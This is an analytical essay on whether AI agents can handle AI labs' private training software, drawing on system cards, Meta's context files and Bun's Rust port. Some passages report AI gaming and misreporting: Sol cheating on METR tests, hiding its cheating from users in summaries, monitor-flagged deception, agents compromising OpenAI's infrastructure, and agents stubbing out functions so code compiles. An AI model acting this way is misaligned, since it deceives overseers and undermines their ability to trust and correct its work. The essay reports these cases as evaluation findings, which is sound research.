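The model still relied on its existing knowledge, since it did far better when it could use a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one. But it didn't need to have seen much Brainfuck. An agent in a lab could similarly write small Python programs to check a parallelism layout or compare two versions of a calculation.

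Not every agent could do this. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%, although it scored within a few points of the best agents on a well-known test of ordinary programming. Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the successful method to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. It solved 64 when the researchers also gave it a small library of working helper code that contained no solved problems. With the same library, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved only from 4 to 7.

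Experience of running code also helps models use unfamiliar libraries. Li and colleagues built a system that stores successful code and notes on past failures, then shows the relevant ones to the model in later tasks. One note was to convert inputs to ndonnx arrays first, the step that Zhang and colleagues' model had missed. Success on a single attempt rose by an average of 18 percentage points without retraining. However, the later tasks used the same two libraries as the earlier ones, and every task had tests with a clear pass or fail result.

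Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language that Huawei released in 2024, is a more realistic stand-in for a lab's private software than rare joke languages are. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) gives examples of an agent learning Cangjie during a task and writing correct programs with the language's own types and libraries. These examples are selected successes, so they show that an agent can do this but not how reliably.

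### Karpathy's agents in 2026

Karpathy's own use of agents changed a lot within a few months. In February 2026 he proposed the term "agentic engineering" for work in which "you are not writing the code directly 99% of the time" (quoted in Garry's List). In March he released autoresearch, a project in which an agent changes training code, runs it, measures the result and keeps the change if it helps. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his agents ran 700 experiments in two days.

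According to the newsletter The AI Corner, the agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already spent months tuning. One added a missing multiplier to the model's attention mechanism, the part that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. The changes cut training time in his benchmark by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In a June post about Claude Fable 5, reproduced on Willison's blog, Karpathy listed automatic code optimisation among the things people could now just ask for. He also mentioned custom software for tracking a single project's training runs.

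This weakens his 2025 report as evidence about current agents, but the two experiences aren't directly comparable. In 2025 he wanted agents to help write an unusual program in his own style, whereas in 2026 they had to improve a metric by making small changes to a program that already worked. Nanochat had also been public for several months by then, so newer models may have been trained on it.

### When experiments are slow

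The agents that succeeded had fast feedback. Seven hundred experiments in two days is about one every four minutes, if they ran one after another. A Brainfuck program runs in moments, and its output is either right or wrong. In an interview summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy argues more generally that AI improves fastest at tasks with reliably checkable results, because those tasks provide a clearer training signal.

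An agent can test far fewer changes at frontier scale. If each of 700 experiments needed all of Llama 3's GPUs for just an hour, they would take 29 days. No lab would allow that for routine changes, so an agent would have to do most of its testing on smaller jobs.

Small tests would still catch many mistakes. A call to a nonexistent function fails even on one GPU, and a test on eight GPUs would expose the wrong division in the invented lab if the agent compared gradient sizes. Other problems, such as the pauses that slowed ByteDance's training, become serious only at full size. An agent that removed the fix for such a problem might see no difference in a small test and conclude that the fix was unnecessary.

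For these problems, a record of an earlier full-size run can replace some of the experiments an agent doesn't have the budget to run. A lab could give its agents the logs, the history of code changes and the messages engineers exchanged when something went wrong.

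## How well do agents already work inside the labs' own systems?

For several model generations, OpenAI has tested new models on problems from its own research, giving them internal code and sometimes the records of the original jobs. It publishes the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. These tests are the most direct public evidence on whether agents can work with a lab's private software. Their main weakness is that OpenAI chose the problems and graded the answers itself, and outsiders can't rerun the tests.

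The company uses these tests to judge how much its models could contribute to AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) defines the "High" threshold for this ability as matching "a performant mid-career research engineer". GPT-5.5 fell short of this threshold in April 2026, as did all three GPT-5.6 models in July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### Routine changes and old mysteries

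Monorepo-Bench, one of the older evaluations, measures ordinary programming in a large internal repository. The agent starts with the code as it stood before an engineer made a change. It reads a description of the change, edits the files with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 59.33% of these tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.00%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models. In July, OpenAI dropped the test because it was "becoming saturated", meaning that scores were getting too close to the ceiling to distinguish models. About 60% seems too low to be a ceiling, so either GPT-5.6 did far better or many of the remaining tasks were impossible for some other reason. OpenAI doesn't explain which.

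Even 59% is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument that agents fail on private code, but it fits a weaker version quite well. People at OpenAI wrote the task descriptions and hints, so someone who knew the code had already decided what needed changing. Hints can also contain the unwritten knowledge that an agent lacks.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which OpenAI was already using when it released GPT-5.2, was much harder. The test consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. Some of them affected the outcome of large training runs. A problem might be an unexpectedly slow job, or a training metric that looked wrong because of a subtle bug. The model gets the code and files left by the original runs and has to find and explain the cause.

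This is closer to the troubleshooting at ByteDance than anything else in the public tests, and the models did very badly.

| Model | Score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Equivalent number of problems out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.16% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% (press reports) | 0.3 |

The first four scores come from the cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The fractional scores are presumably averages over several attempts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, and the mini model did better than the larger version. But every model averaged fewer than two correct diagnoses, so a single lucky answer could reorder the ranking.

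GPT-5.4 Thinking completed 59% of the routine changes in the company's systems but diagnosed 4% of the unexplained problems in those same systems. People who expect undocumented expertise to be a serious barrier would have predicted this pattern. An agent can carry out a specified change, but it struggles to work out what went wrong in a system it has never operated.

### Some of the problems had no solution

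This evidence became weaker in July, when OpenAI dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A as well. A review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. OpenAI does not say how many.

The number of unsolvable problems makes a big difference. If *u* of the 20 problems were unsolvable, even a perfect model could score only (20 − *u*)/20, so a model's success rate on the solvable problems was its published score multiplied by 20/(20 − *u*). With five unsolvable problems, GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% becomes 11%, and with ten it becomes 17%. To reach 50%, about 17 of the 20 problems would have to be unsolvable, which seems too many to describe as "some". The models were probably weak at these problems, but their published scores are too low, and nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

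It also matters why the problems were unsolvable. If the test left out a file that the original team had used, the failure was a fault in the test and has no bearing on undocumented expertise. But if the team had solved the problem by running new jobs on the cluster, or because one engineer remembered a similar failure, then the model failed because the written record didn't contain enough to find the answer, as people who believe in the barrier would expect. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with both possibilities.

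### Forty-one bugs

Results are much more favourable on a newer test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI that originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model being tested has to rediscover a misbehaving model or a badly designed training environment without being told what to look for.

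GPT-5.5's median score in April was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the July release, did meaningfully better. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 78.05% for the company's new flagship model, consistent with solving 32 of 41 bugs.

The April and September figures may not be strictly comparable, because 50.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of bugs and OpenAI may have changed how it calculates the score. Astra's result also has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, because there are only 41 bugs. The rise since April is still too large to put down to luck, but the other two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, scored slightly lower than their predecessors.

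Astra remains below OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High capability on this test. An appendix to the same card says "Critical", the level above High, but this may be a mistake. OpenAI says some of the bugs Astra couldn't solve may take experienced researchers hours or days.

This is strong evidence that an agent with access to a lab's code and experiment records can find many of the faults in them, but weaker evidence that it can run a training job at frontier scale. OpenAI says that many of the debugging tasks require searching through large amounts of information but "do not require novel infrastructure". A language model can read a huge codebase much faster than a person, so agents are likely to do well on these tasks early. OpenAI expects this too, and calls the tasks a possible "early bellwether" for research ability.

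The choice of bugs probably also helps the models. OpenAI could only include a bug if a person had found its cause and enough evidence survived to build a test. This rules out faults that went away after a restart or that nobody noticed. Outside the six auditing tasks, the model presumably also knows that there is a bug to find, whereas the engineers in the invented example of the missing division had no reason to ask anyone to look.

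OpenAI also graded generously in a separate analysis of GPT-5.5, which used rough estimates of how long each bug would have taken a researcher. A model passed if it gave any help that would have let the researcher make progress again, including a partial explanation. Even so, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs with longer estimates.

### Programming an unfamiliar chip

KernelGen 1P tests a different layer of the training stack. The agent has to write and speed up kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices, and a slow kernel can waste a lot of an expensive cluster's capacity. The agent gets a development environment, reference materials, and tests of correctness and speed. It isn't allowed to do the calculation on the host computer instead of the chip, or to tamper with the benchmark.

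OpenAI reports that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra perform "strongly" on this task, which it says requires understanding unfamiliar hardware, fixing wrong results and reducing delays. There is presumably very little public code for OpenAI's hardware, so this ought to be one of the agents' worst tasks if they depended heavily on having seen similar public code.

As with Brainfuck, the agent gets fast feedback. A lab can easily provide this for kernels, which run in a fraction of a second on one chip, but not for a fault that appears only after two weeks on the full cluster.

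| Test | What the agent receives | What it must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Internal repository, with a description of the change and hints | Write code that passes hidden tests | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 59.33%. Dropped in July 2026 |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Code and files from past runs | Explain what had delayed a major project | GPT-5.2-Codex: 8.33%. Dropped in July 2026 |
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Real bugs from internal experiments | Find and resolve the bug | GPT-6 Astra: 78.05% |
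| KernelGen 1P | Tools, reference materials and tests for OpenAI's hardware | Write a correct, faster kernel | GPT-6 Astra: "strongly" |

OpenAI's July suite also includes three tests that don't depend on its private systems. In one, NanoGPT, the agent must train a small language model to a target as quickly as possible on a single GPU. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI says that success at this size doesn't show that a model can run frontier-scale training.

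### Skill or familiarity?

Astra might do well on OpenAI's bugs because it is good at debugging, or because OpenAI trained it on the company's own code or even on the discussions in which researchers worked out what the bugs were. The cards don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists three sources of training data: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Internal code might fall under the last category, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. The training data section of the Astra card is even less specific, referring only to "diverse datasets".

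In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known security flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had already learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.

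OpenAI then built a version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on it was 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original test and 5.5% on the new one. Memory doesn't explain the whole drop, because the original test gives credit for partial progress and the new flaws may be harder. But the drop is a reason to be cautious about any test built from old problems, and OpenAI hasn't reported a similar fresh version of its debugging test.

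The same card also reports a contrasting result on SRE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The benchmark has 262 tasks, made by compiling 19 unpublished programs in various ways. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can't have learned these programs from public code, so it must have worked out much of how they function from the programs themselves, though a training stack is far larger than these programs.

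Which explanation is right doesn't much affect whether agents can take over work inside OpenAI. If Astra's score reflects general skill, private software was less of an obstacle than people expected. If it reflects training on internal records, the obstacle was real, but OpenAI has partly overcome it. The difference matters more to a company that wants to use Astra on its own private software, because it would benefit from Astra's general skill but not from its familiarity with OpenAI's systems.

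### How Sol trained Luna

Tests only approximate real work on a training stack. The best-known example of real work is from July 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and announced that Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the family. Post-training takes place after a model has learned from its main body of text, and gives it particular skills and ways of behaving.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding agents. Sol had to find suitable training configurations, choose the GPUs, launch the training script and check that the job was running properly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

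Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol only had to adapt a working setup to a smaller model and run the job. He still thought it was "a huge deal", because the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Both descriptions can be true. Adapting a configuration isn't trivial, since a smaller model may need a different parallelism scheme. But the existing setup contained many decisions that people had made, probably after many failed experiments, and Sol could reuse those decisions even without the reasons for them. That works well when the new job is similar to the old one, and two models from the same family are about as similar as two jobs in a lab are likely to be.

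Sol did less well when it had no recipe to start from. In PostTrainBench Lite, another of the July tests, an agent gets a small public model, one GPU and five hours to improve the model at a task such as mathematics or programming, and must choose the data and training method itself. Sol did better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably design and carry out a full recipe for different models and goals. They also sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation, which made the results worse.

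The Luna job is also a single success chosen for a product launch. OpenAI's public account doesn't include any failures or a comparison with how well the researchers' own version of Luna would have turned out. The company did report that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an index that combines its internal tests of AI research work. The index covers debugging, kernels, training recipes and experiments, so it is a broader measure than one post-training job, but it has all the weaknesses of its component tests.

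### Can researchers trust what the agents report?

An agent that runs a training job also has to report honestly on how it went. If it hides a problem or claims a result it didn't get, it leaves the engineers with another silent error.

Independent testers had doubts about Sol on this point. METR tried to measure the length of software task that Sol could complete, but found so much cheating that it didn't consider the result robust. The cheating included exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies. METR then looked at other results and at incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This is one of the few outside judgements on the question, although it answers a much more demanding one than whether agents can handle a private codebase. (This account follows OpenAI's summary of METR's report.)

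The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. Sol often described its own strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out in its summary for the user, which would have misled anyone who read only the summary.

OpenAI also reruns its employees' real Codex tasks in simulation to see how a new model would behave. Across 50,319 tasks, its automated monitoring system flagged minor misbehaviour in 14.80% of tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ignored instructions, concealed uncertainty and deception fell the most. The system flagged more serious misbehaviour in only 42 tasks for the newer model and 66 for the older one. Some of its judgements will be wrong. But a minor flag on about one task in seven means researchers still have a lot of checking to do, especially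 for work that no test can verify.

Safety concerns can also keep agents away from systems they are able to use. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Astra later had to pass an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

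### Agents in everyday research

Even so, researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All the figures in the report are OpenAI's own. "Researcher" in them means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the data cover most but not all of their agent use.

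By mid-August the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

Running time measures activity, so it would rise just as much if five agents spent a day failing to fix the same bug. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The cause of that increase is also unclear, because the company had much more computing power by then.

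OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of AI research work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, the latter being part of run management. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

The most relevant evidence in the report suggests that researchers at OpenAI are asking each other for help less often. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance has declined during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers have also been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Colleagues say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the internal research infrastructure.

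Office hours are a classic way to pass on undocumented expertise. A researcher describes a strange error, and someone from the infrastructure team recognises it. If agents can now answer many questions like this, either the answers were already in the code and documents or the agents can work them out by experiment. In that case, much of what the infrastructure teams knew was what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and people asked them because asking was easier than searching.

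This doesn't show that all of their knowledge was like that. Agents may have taken over the common questions and left the rare ones, which would reduce attendance a lot without removing the need for experts. People could also be sending more private messages, which OpenAI's count of channel posts wouldn't include. Most researchers' experiments are much smaller than a frontier-scale run, so the questions they bring to office hours are probably different from those that come up during one.

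When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it also reported that the share of its computing power going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold over the previous six months, and that the volume of text its agents processed or produced had grown about 22-fold. The company acknowledged that neither number directly measures research progress.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with humans responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The two companies may differ less than these statements suggest, because a researcher makes many small decisions about direction in a day, such as which setting to try next. An agent could make nearly all of them while people kept the few that determine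 what the lab works on.

### How often people step in

OpenAI also looked at whether its agents succeed at tasks researchers had given them. It used another AI system to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for both easier and harder tasks, with difficulty based on how long a person would have taken.

The agents often needed help, though. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That share excludes failed tasks, so if, for example, 70% of such tasks succeeded, agents completed fewer than 35% of all such tasks without help.

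People may have intervened for many reasons. A researcher might have changed their mind about what they wanted, stopped the agent from wasting GPU time, or corrected an ordinary coding mistake. They might also have told the agent something it had no way of finding out, such as that a dataset was out of date or that a colleague had already tried the same idea. Only this last kind of intervention is a sign of missing knowledge, but OpenAI counts all the interventions together.

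## Can the missing knowledge be written down for agents?

When a researcher steps in because an agent lacks a fact, the lab can write that fact down for the next agent. This changes what the model reads but not its parameters, so it takes little compute and works with any model. Knowing what to write is hard because experts rarely notice what they take for granted. A lab can also change the software so that agents need to know less.

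### Meta's 59 context files

In April 2026, Meta described trying the first approach on one of its data-processing pipelines. The pipeline has more than 4,100 files in four repositories and three programming languages, and adding a single data field requires matching changes in six subsystems. Agents struggled with this, guessing and exploring repeatedly and often writing code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

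Meta responded with more than 50 specialised agent tasks. Two agents mapped the code, and 11 others read every file and answered five questions about each module:

1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which non-obvious patterns make builds fail?
4. Which other modules does it depend on?
5. What "tribal knowledge" do the code comments contain?

Two more agents turned the answers into context files, which are short documents that explain part of a codebase to agents. Other agents criticised the drafts, corrected them and tested them on sample questions. Meta ended up with 59 files of 25–35 lines each. Each file lists commands to copy, the three to five most important source files, any non-obvious patterns, and pointers to related files.

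The agents also found more than 50 patterns that, according to Meta, nobody had written down before. For example, two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and anyone who swaps the names gets wrong output without an error message. Dozens of values in the code are marked "deprecated" but must never be deleted, because the system's data storage format still depends on them. An agent tidying up this code would probably assume they were unused.

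In tests on six tasks, agents with the context files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also says that working out how to make a complex change now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and conversations with engineers.

### Where the knowledge came from

The test covered only six tasks, and Meta calls the results preliminary. The 40% figure also measures effort rather than correctness. An agent may make fewer tool calls because it found the right answer sooner or because it stopped looking sooner.

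Other agents reviewed the files in three rounds, over which the files' average quality score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. The reviewers could check that every file path mentioned in the files existed, and Meta reports that all the paths did. But an agent can't easily notice that a file leaves out something the agent has never heard of.

At least one of Meta's numbers looks wrong. The company says all 59 files together take up less than 0.1% of a modern model's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. At about 1,000 tokens each, the files total about 59,000 tokens, or about 6% of a million-token window. A single file would take up about 0.1%.

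In the process Meta describes, the agents read files, and the fifth question is specifically about code comments. The facts they recovered must therefore have been in the code already, at least implicitly, although Meta says the knowledge had previously existed only in engineers' heads. Most of what Meta calls tribal knowledge was thus private written knowledge that nobody had collected, rather than undocumented expertise in the strict sense.

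If an agent can extract from the code what engineers believe is only in their heads, the barrier to automating a lab's work is lower than the engineers think. The same procedure would probably have explained the missing division in the invented training stack, but not a workaround whose reason nobody had recorded.

Mistakes are also easier to catch in a data pipeline than in a training stack. If someone uses the wrong field name, the error appears in the output, and a person who knows what the output should be can find it the same day. Training software has many rules that matter only during a long run on thousands of GPUs, and the code may contain little evidence of them.

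### Do context files make agents more successful?

More careful tests of context files on public code have had less encouraging results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had already written context files. The researchers removed those files, kept them, or replaced them with files the agents had generated, and then tested the agents' code.

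| Average success rate of the four agents | No context file | Agent-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, popular repositories | 48.8% | 48.3% | None existed |
| 138 tasks, lesser-known repositories | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

These differences are too small to mean much, since each agent's success rate has a standard error of about three or four percentage points. Agent-written files had a clearer effect on cost. They made the agents search more, run more tests and take more steps, which raised costs by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

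In its own account, Meta responds to a finding of this kind without naming the study. It says researchers tested context files on codebases such as Django and matplotlib, which models had already learned in training, so the files added no new information. Meta's pipeline, by contrast, is private, and its files are short, reviewed and loaded only when relevant.

If Meta means this study, its reply covers only half of the evidence, because agent-written files didn't help on the 12 lesser-known repositories either. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no consistent difference between tasks from before and after each model's training data cutoff.

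Another of their experiments supports Meta, though. When they deleted all the other documentation from the lesser-known repositories, agent-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own files. Meta's pipeline was closer to this condition, because only about 5% of its modules had any guidance for agents. But the agents in the experiment wrote their files before the researchers deleted the documentation, so they may have been summarising it. The result shows that a summary helps when there is nothing else to read, but not that an agent can find out what no document contains.

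The agents also followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A lab can therefore expect an agent to obey a line such as "never delete these values" if someone knows to write it.

The task descriptions may also have left little for a context file to add. For the second set of tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent write detailed descriptions that included the expected behaviour. A researcher in a hurry will usually give an agent much less detail.

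*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted 17 tasks from three repositories with no context file, with the developers' context file always in view, or with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Across 288 runs, the differences in success were small and inconsistent. But with so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time.

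Khatri then looked at runs that had narrowly failed, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than facts about the repository. In one task, the agent had to renew a login credential before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. Inside a company, though, renewing credentials early could easily be an unwritten rule, so it isn't always clear whether an agent lacked skill or knowledge.

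For training software, a finding about slow tests matters more than the success rates. A context file in one repository warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and the warning cut the time it took to finish by about a quarter. The sample was only five tasks, but a similar warning could save a lot of compute if the slow test needed ten thousand GPUs.

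### Learning from the page

Context files can only help if models can use facts they have just read. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with tasks that require knowledge missing from the models' training data, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks and accompanying texts, which average about 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original test, solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when the researchers removed the texts, so any success above that rate depended on learning from them.

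Models still fail many tasks even when they are given the necessary information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its accompanying text, where most of them are stated explicitly. It also found that twelve methods for helping models learn from such texts did little better than putting the whole text in the prompt. For a lab, this suggests that elaborate retrieval software may matter less than whether the model uses the text it is given. Models newer than GPT-5.1, which dates from 2025, may do better.

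Who writes the instructions also matters. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures the effect of "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts. In three combinations of agent and model, skills prepared by people raised success by 18 to 25 percentage points. Skills that an agent wrote for itself lowered it by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. It also reports that human-prepared skills lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39 points, apparently because they conflicted with an approach that already worked.

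This result may not carry over to Meta's method, which also relied on agents as authors. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills only after seeing the task and used them immediately. They had little to draw on except what the model already knew. The human authors brought outside knowledge, which may explain much of the difference. Meta's agents also had an outside source, since they had read the whole codebase before anyone gave them a task.

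Agents can also improve their instructions by trial and error. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts with a generic skill and refines it over repeated rounds. On SkillsBench, its agent succeeded 60.7% of the time with the refined skills, compared with 56.4% with human-prepared skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills it had written in one go. Human authors therefore seem to lose their advantage once agents can test and revise what they write. Such revision presumably needs fast feedback, which a lab has for kernels but not for decisions in the third week of a training run.

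A large lab would need far more than 59 files, and an agent would have to find the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this by making SkillsBench progressively more realistic. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000.

### Documentation for an in-house chip

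Meta has also used written knowledge on a problem closer to training. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent system that writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, Meta's own family of AI chips. Public code contains almost nothing about programming MTIA, so Meta built a permanent knowledge base of each hardware type's constraints. The system adds the relevant parts to the model's prompt as it works.

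Meta reports that the system produced correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. According to the paper, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, while the system takes hours. Some of its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch versions. Meta uses the system in production, mainly for models that rank advertisements.

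This is good evidence that a lab can make up for missing training data by supplying documentation, since the agents could program hardware that was private. However, the result comes from the whole system, which also generates many candidate kernels, runs them and keeps the best. OpenAI's agents did well on its own hardware under similar conditions. In both cases someone already understood the chip well enough to document it, as the company that designs a chip nearly always does. But nobody designed how a cluster of 16,384 GPUs behaves on a hot afternoon, so there is no designer who can document that behavior for agents.

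### A repository built for agents

Instead of explaining difficult software, a team can have less of it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and let agents write everything. Five months later, the team had about a million lines of code and an internal product with hundreds of users. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

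The team first tried putting all its guidance in one big context file. This failed because the file crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. The team replaced it with a table of contents, about 100 lines long, for a folder of design documents, plans and records of decisions. Automatic checks look for broken links and missing pages, and an agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code.

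Lopopolo's main principle is that anything an agent can't find while working might as well not exist. If colleagues settle a design question in a chat, someone has to put the answer in the repository. When a written rule isn't enough, the team writes a program that rejects code breaking the rule, with an error message that includes instructions for fixing the problem. This is safer than a context file because the agent doesn't have to find or remember the rule.

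The team also preferred what Lopopolo calls "boring" technology, partly because models have seen a lot of it in training. When a public library's behavior was hard to inspect, it was sometimes easier to have the agent write a small replacement. A lab could likewise replace unusual parts of its training stack with standard PyTorch components, so that an agent would more often guess correctly how the code works.

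But labs usually have a reason for unusual code, often speed, as at ByteDance. No lab will readily give up even 10% of its cluster's throughput to make the code more familiar to agents.

Lopopolo warns against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment, and says nobody yet knows how such a codebase holds together over years. The team also had an advantage over a lab with an existing training stack, because it started from nothing and had no older knowledge to lose. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, describes such systems as attempts to make developers' experience explicit, and says "they can only go so far".

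### Half a million lines in eleven days

A project that Anthropic's Jarred Sumner finished in May 2026 shows what agents can do with a large body of old code. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

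Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Unlike in Meta's project, this knowledge came directly from an expert, and three hours was enough to write down a large part of it. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a second document. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

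At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Early on, the agents overwrote each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He fixed these problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

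Bun had an unusually good set of tests, which made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner merged the Rust version only when all the tests passed on all six platforms. Simon Willison later checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it contained the Rust version. Willison (2026) also quoted the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that a project is no longer locked into its choice of language.

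The port broke 19 things that Sumner knows of, all since fixed. Most broke because some code looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A lightly modified public library can mislead an agent in the same way.

One of the 19 is particularly relevant to large training jobs. Bun keeps a list of long file names and extends it in blocks. Each block originally had room for 2,048 names. The agents temporarily reduced this to 64 and nobody changed it back, which cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to about 270,000. Over a million checks passed before users with very large projects hit the limit. The agents had also copied an old mistake from the Zig code without recognising it, and the same change exposed it.

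### What carries over to training software

A lab could rewrite its training stack in a similar way, and its test would be even better in one respect, because it could give the old and new versions the same batch of text and compare every gradient. The gradients should match exactly if both versions add numbers in the same order, as in Meta's check on Llama 3. An agent could run thousands of these comparisons on a few GPUs.

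An agent can also translate code exactly without knowing why each line is there, because it only has to preserve what the line does. But the translation keeps the code's oddities, and someone still has to understand them when the lab wants to change something. If a lab simplifies its code to make it easier for agents, it needs to know why the oddities are there to decide which ones to remove.

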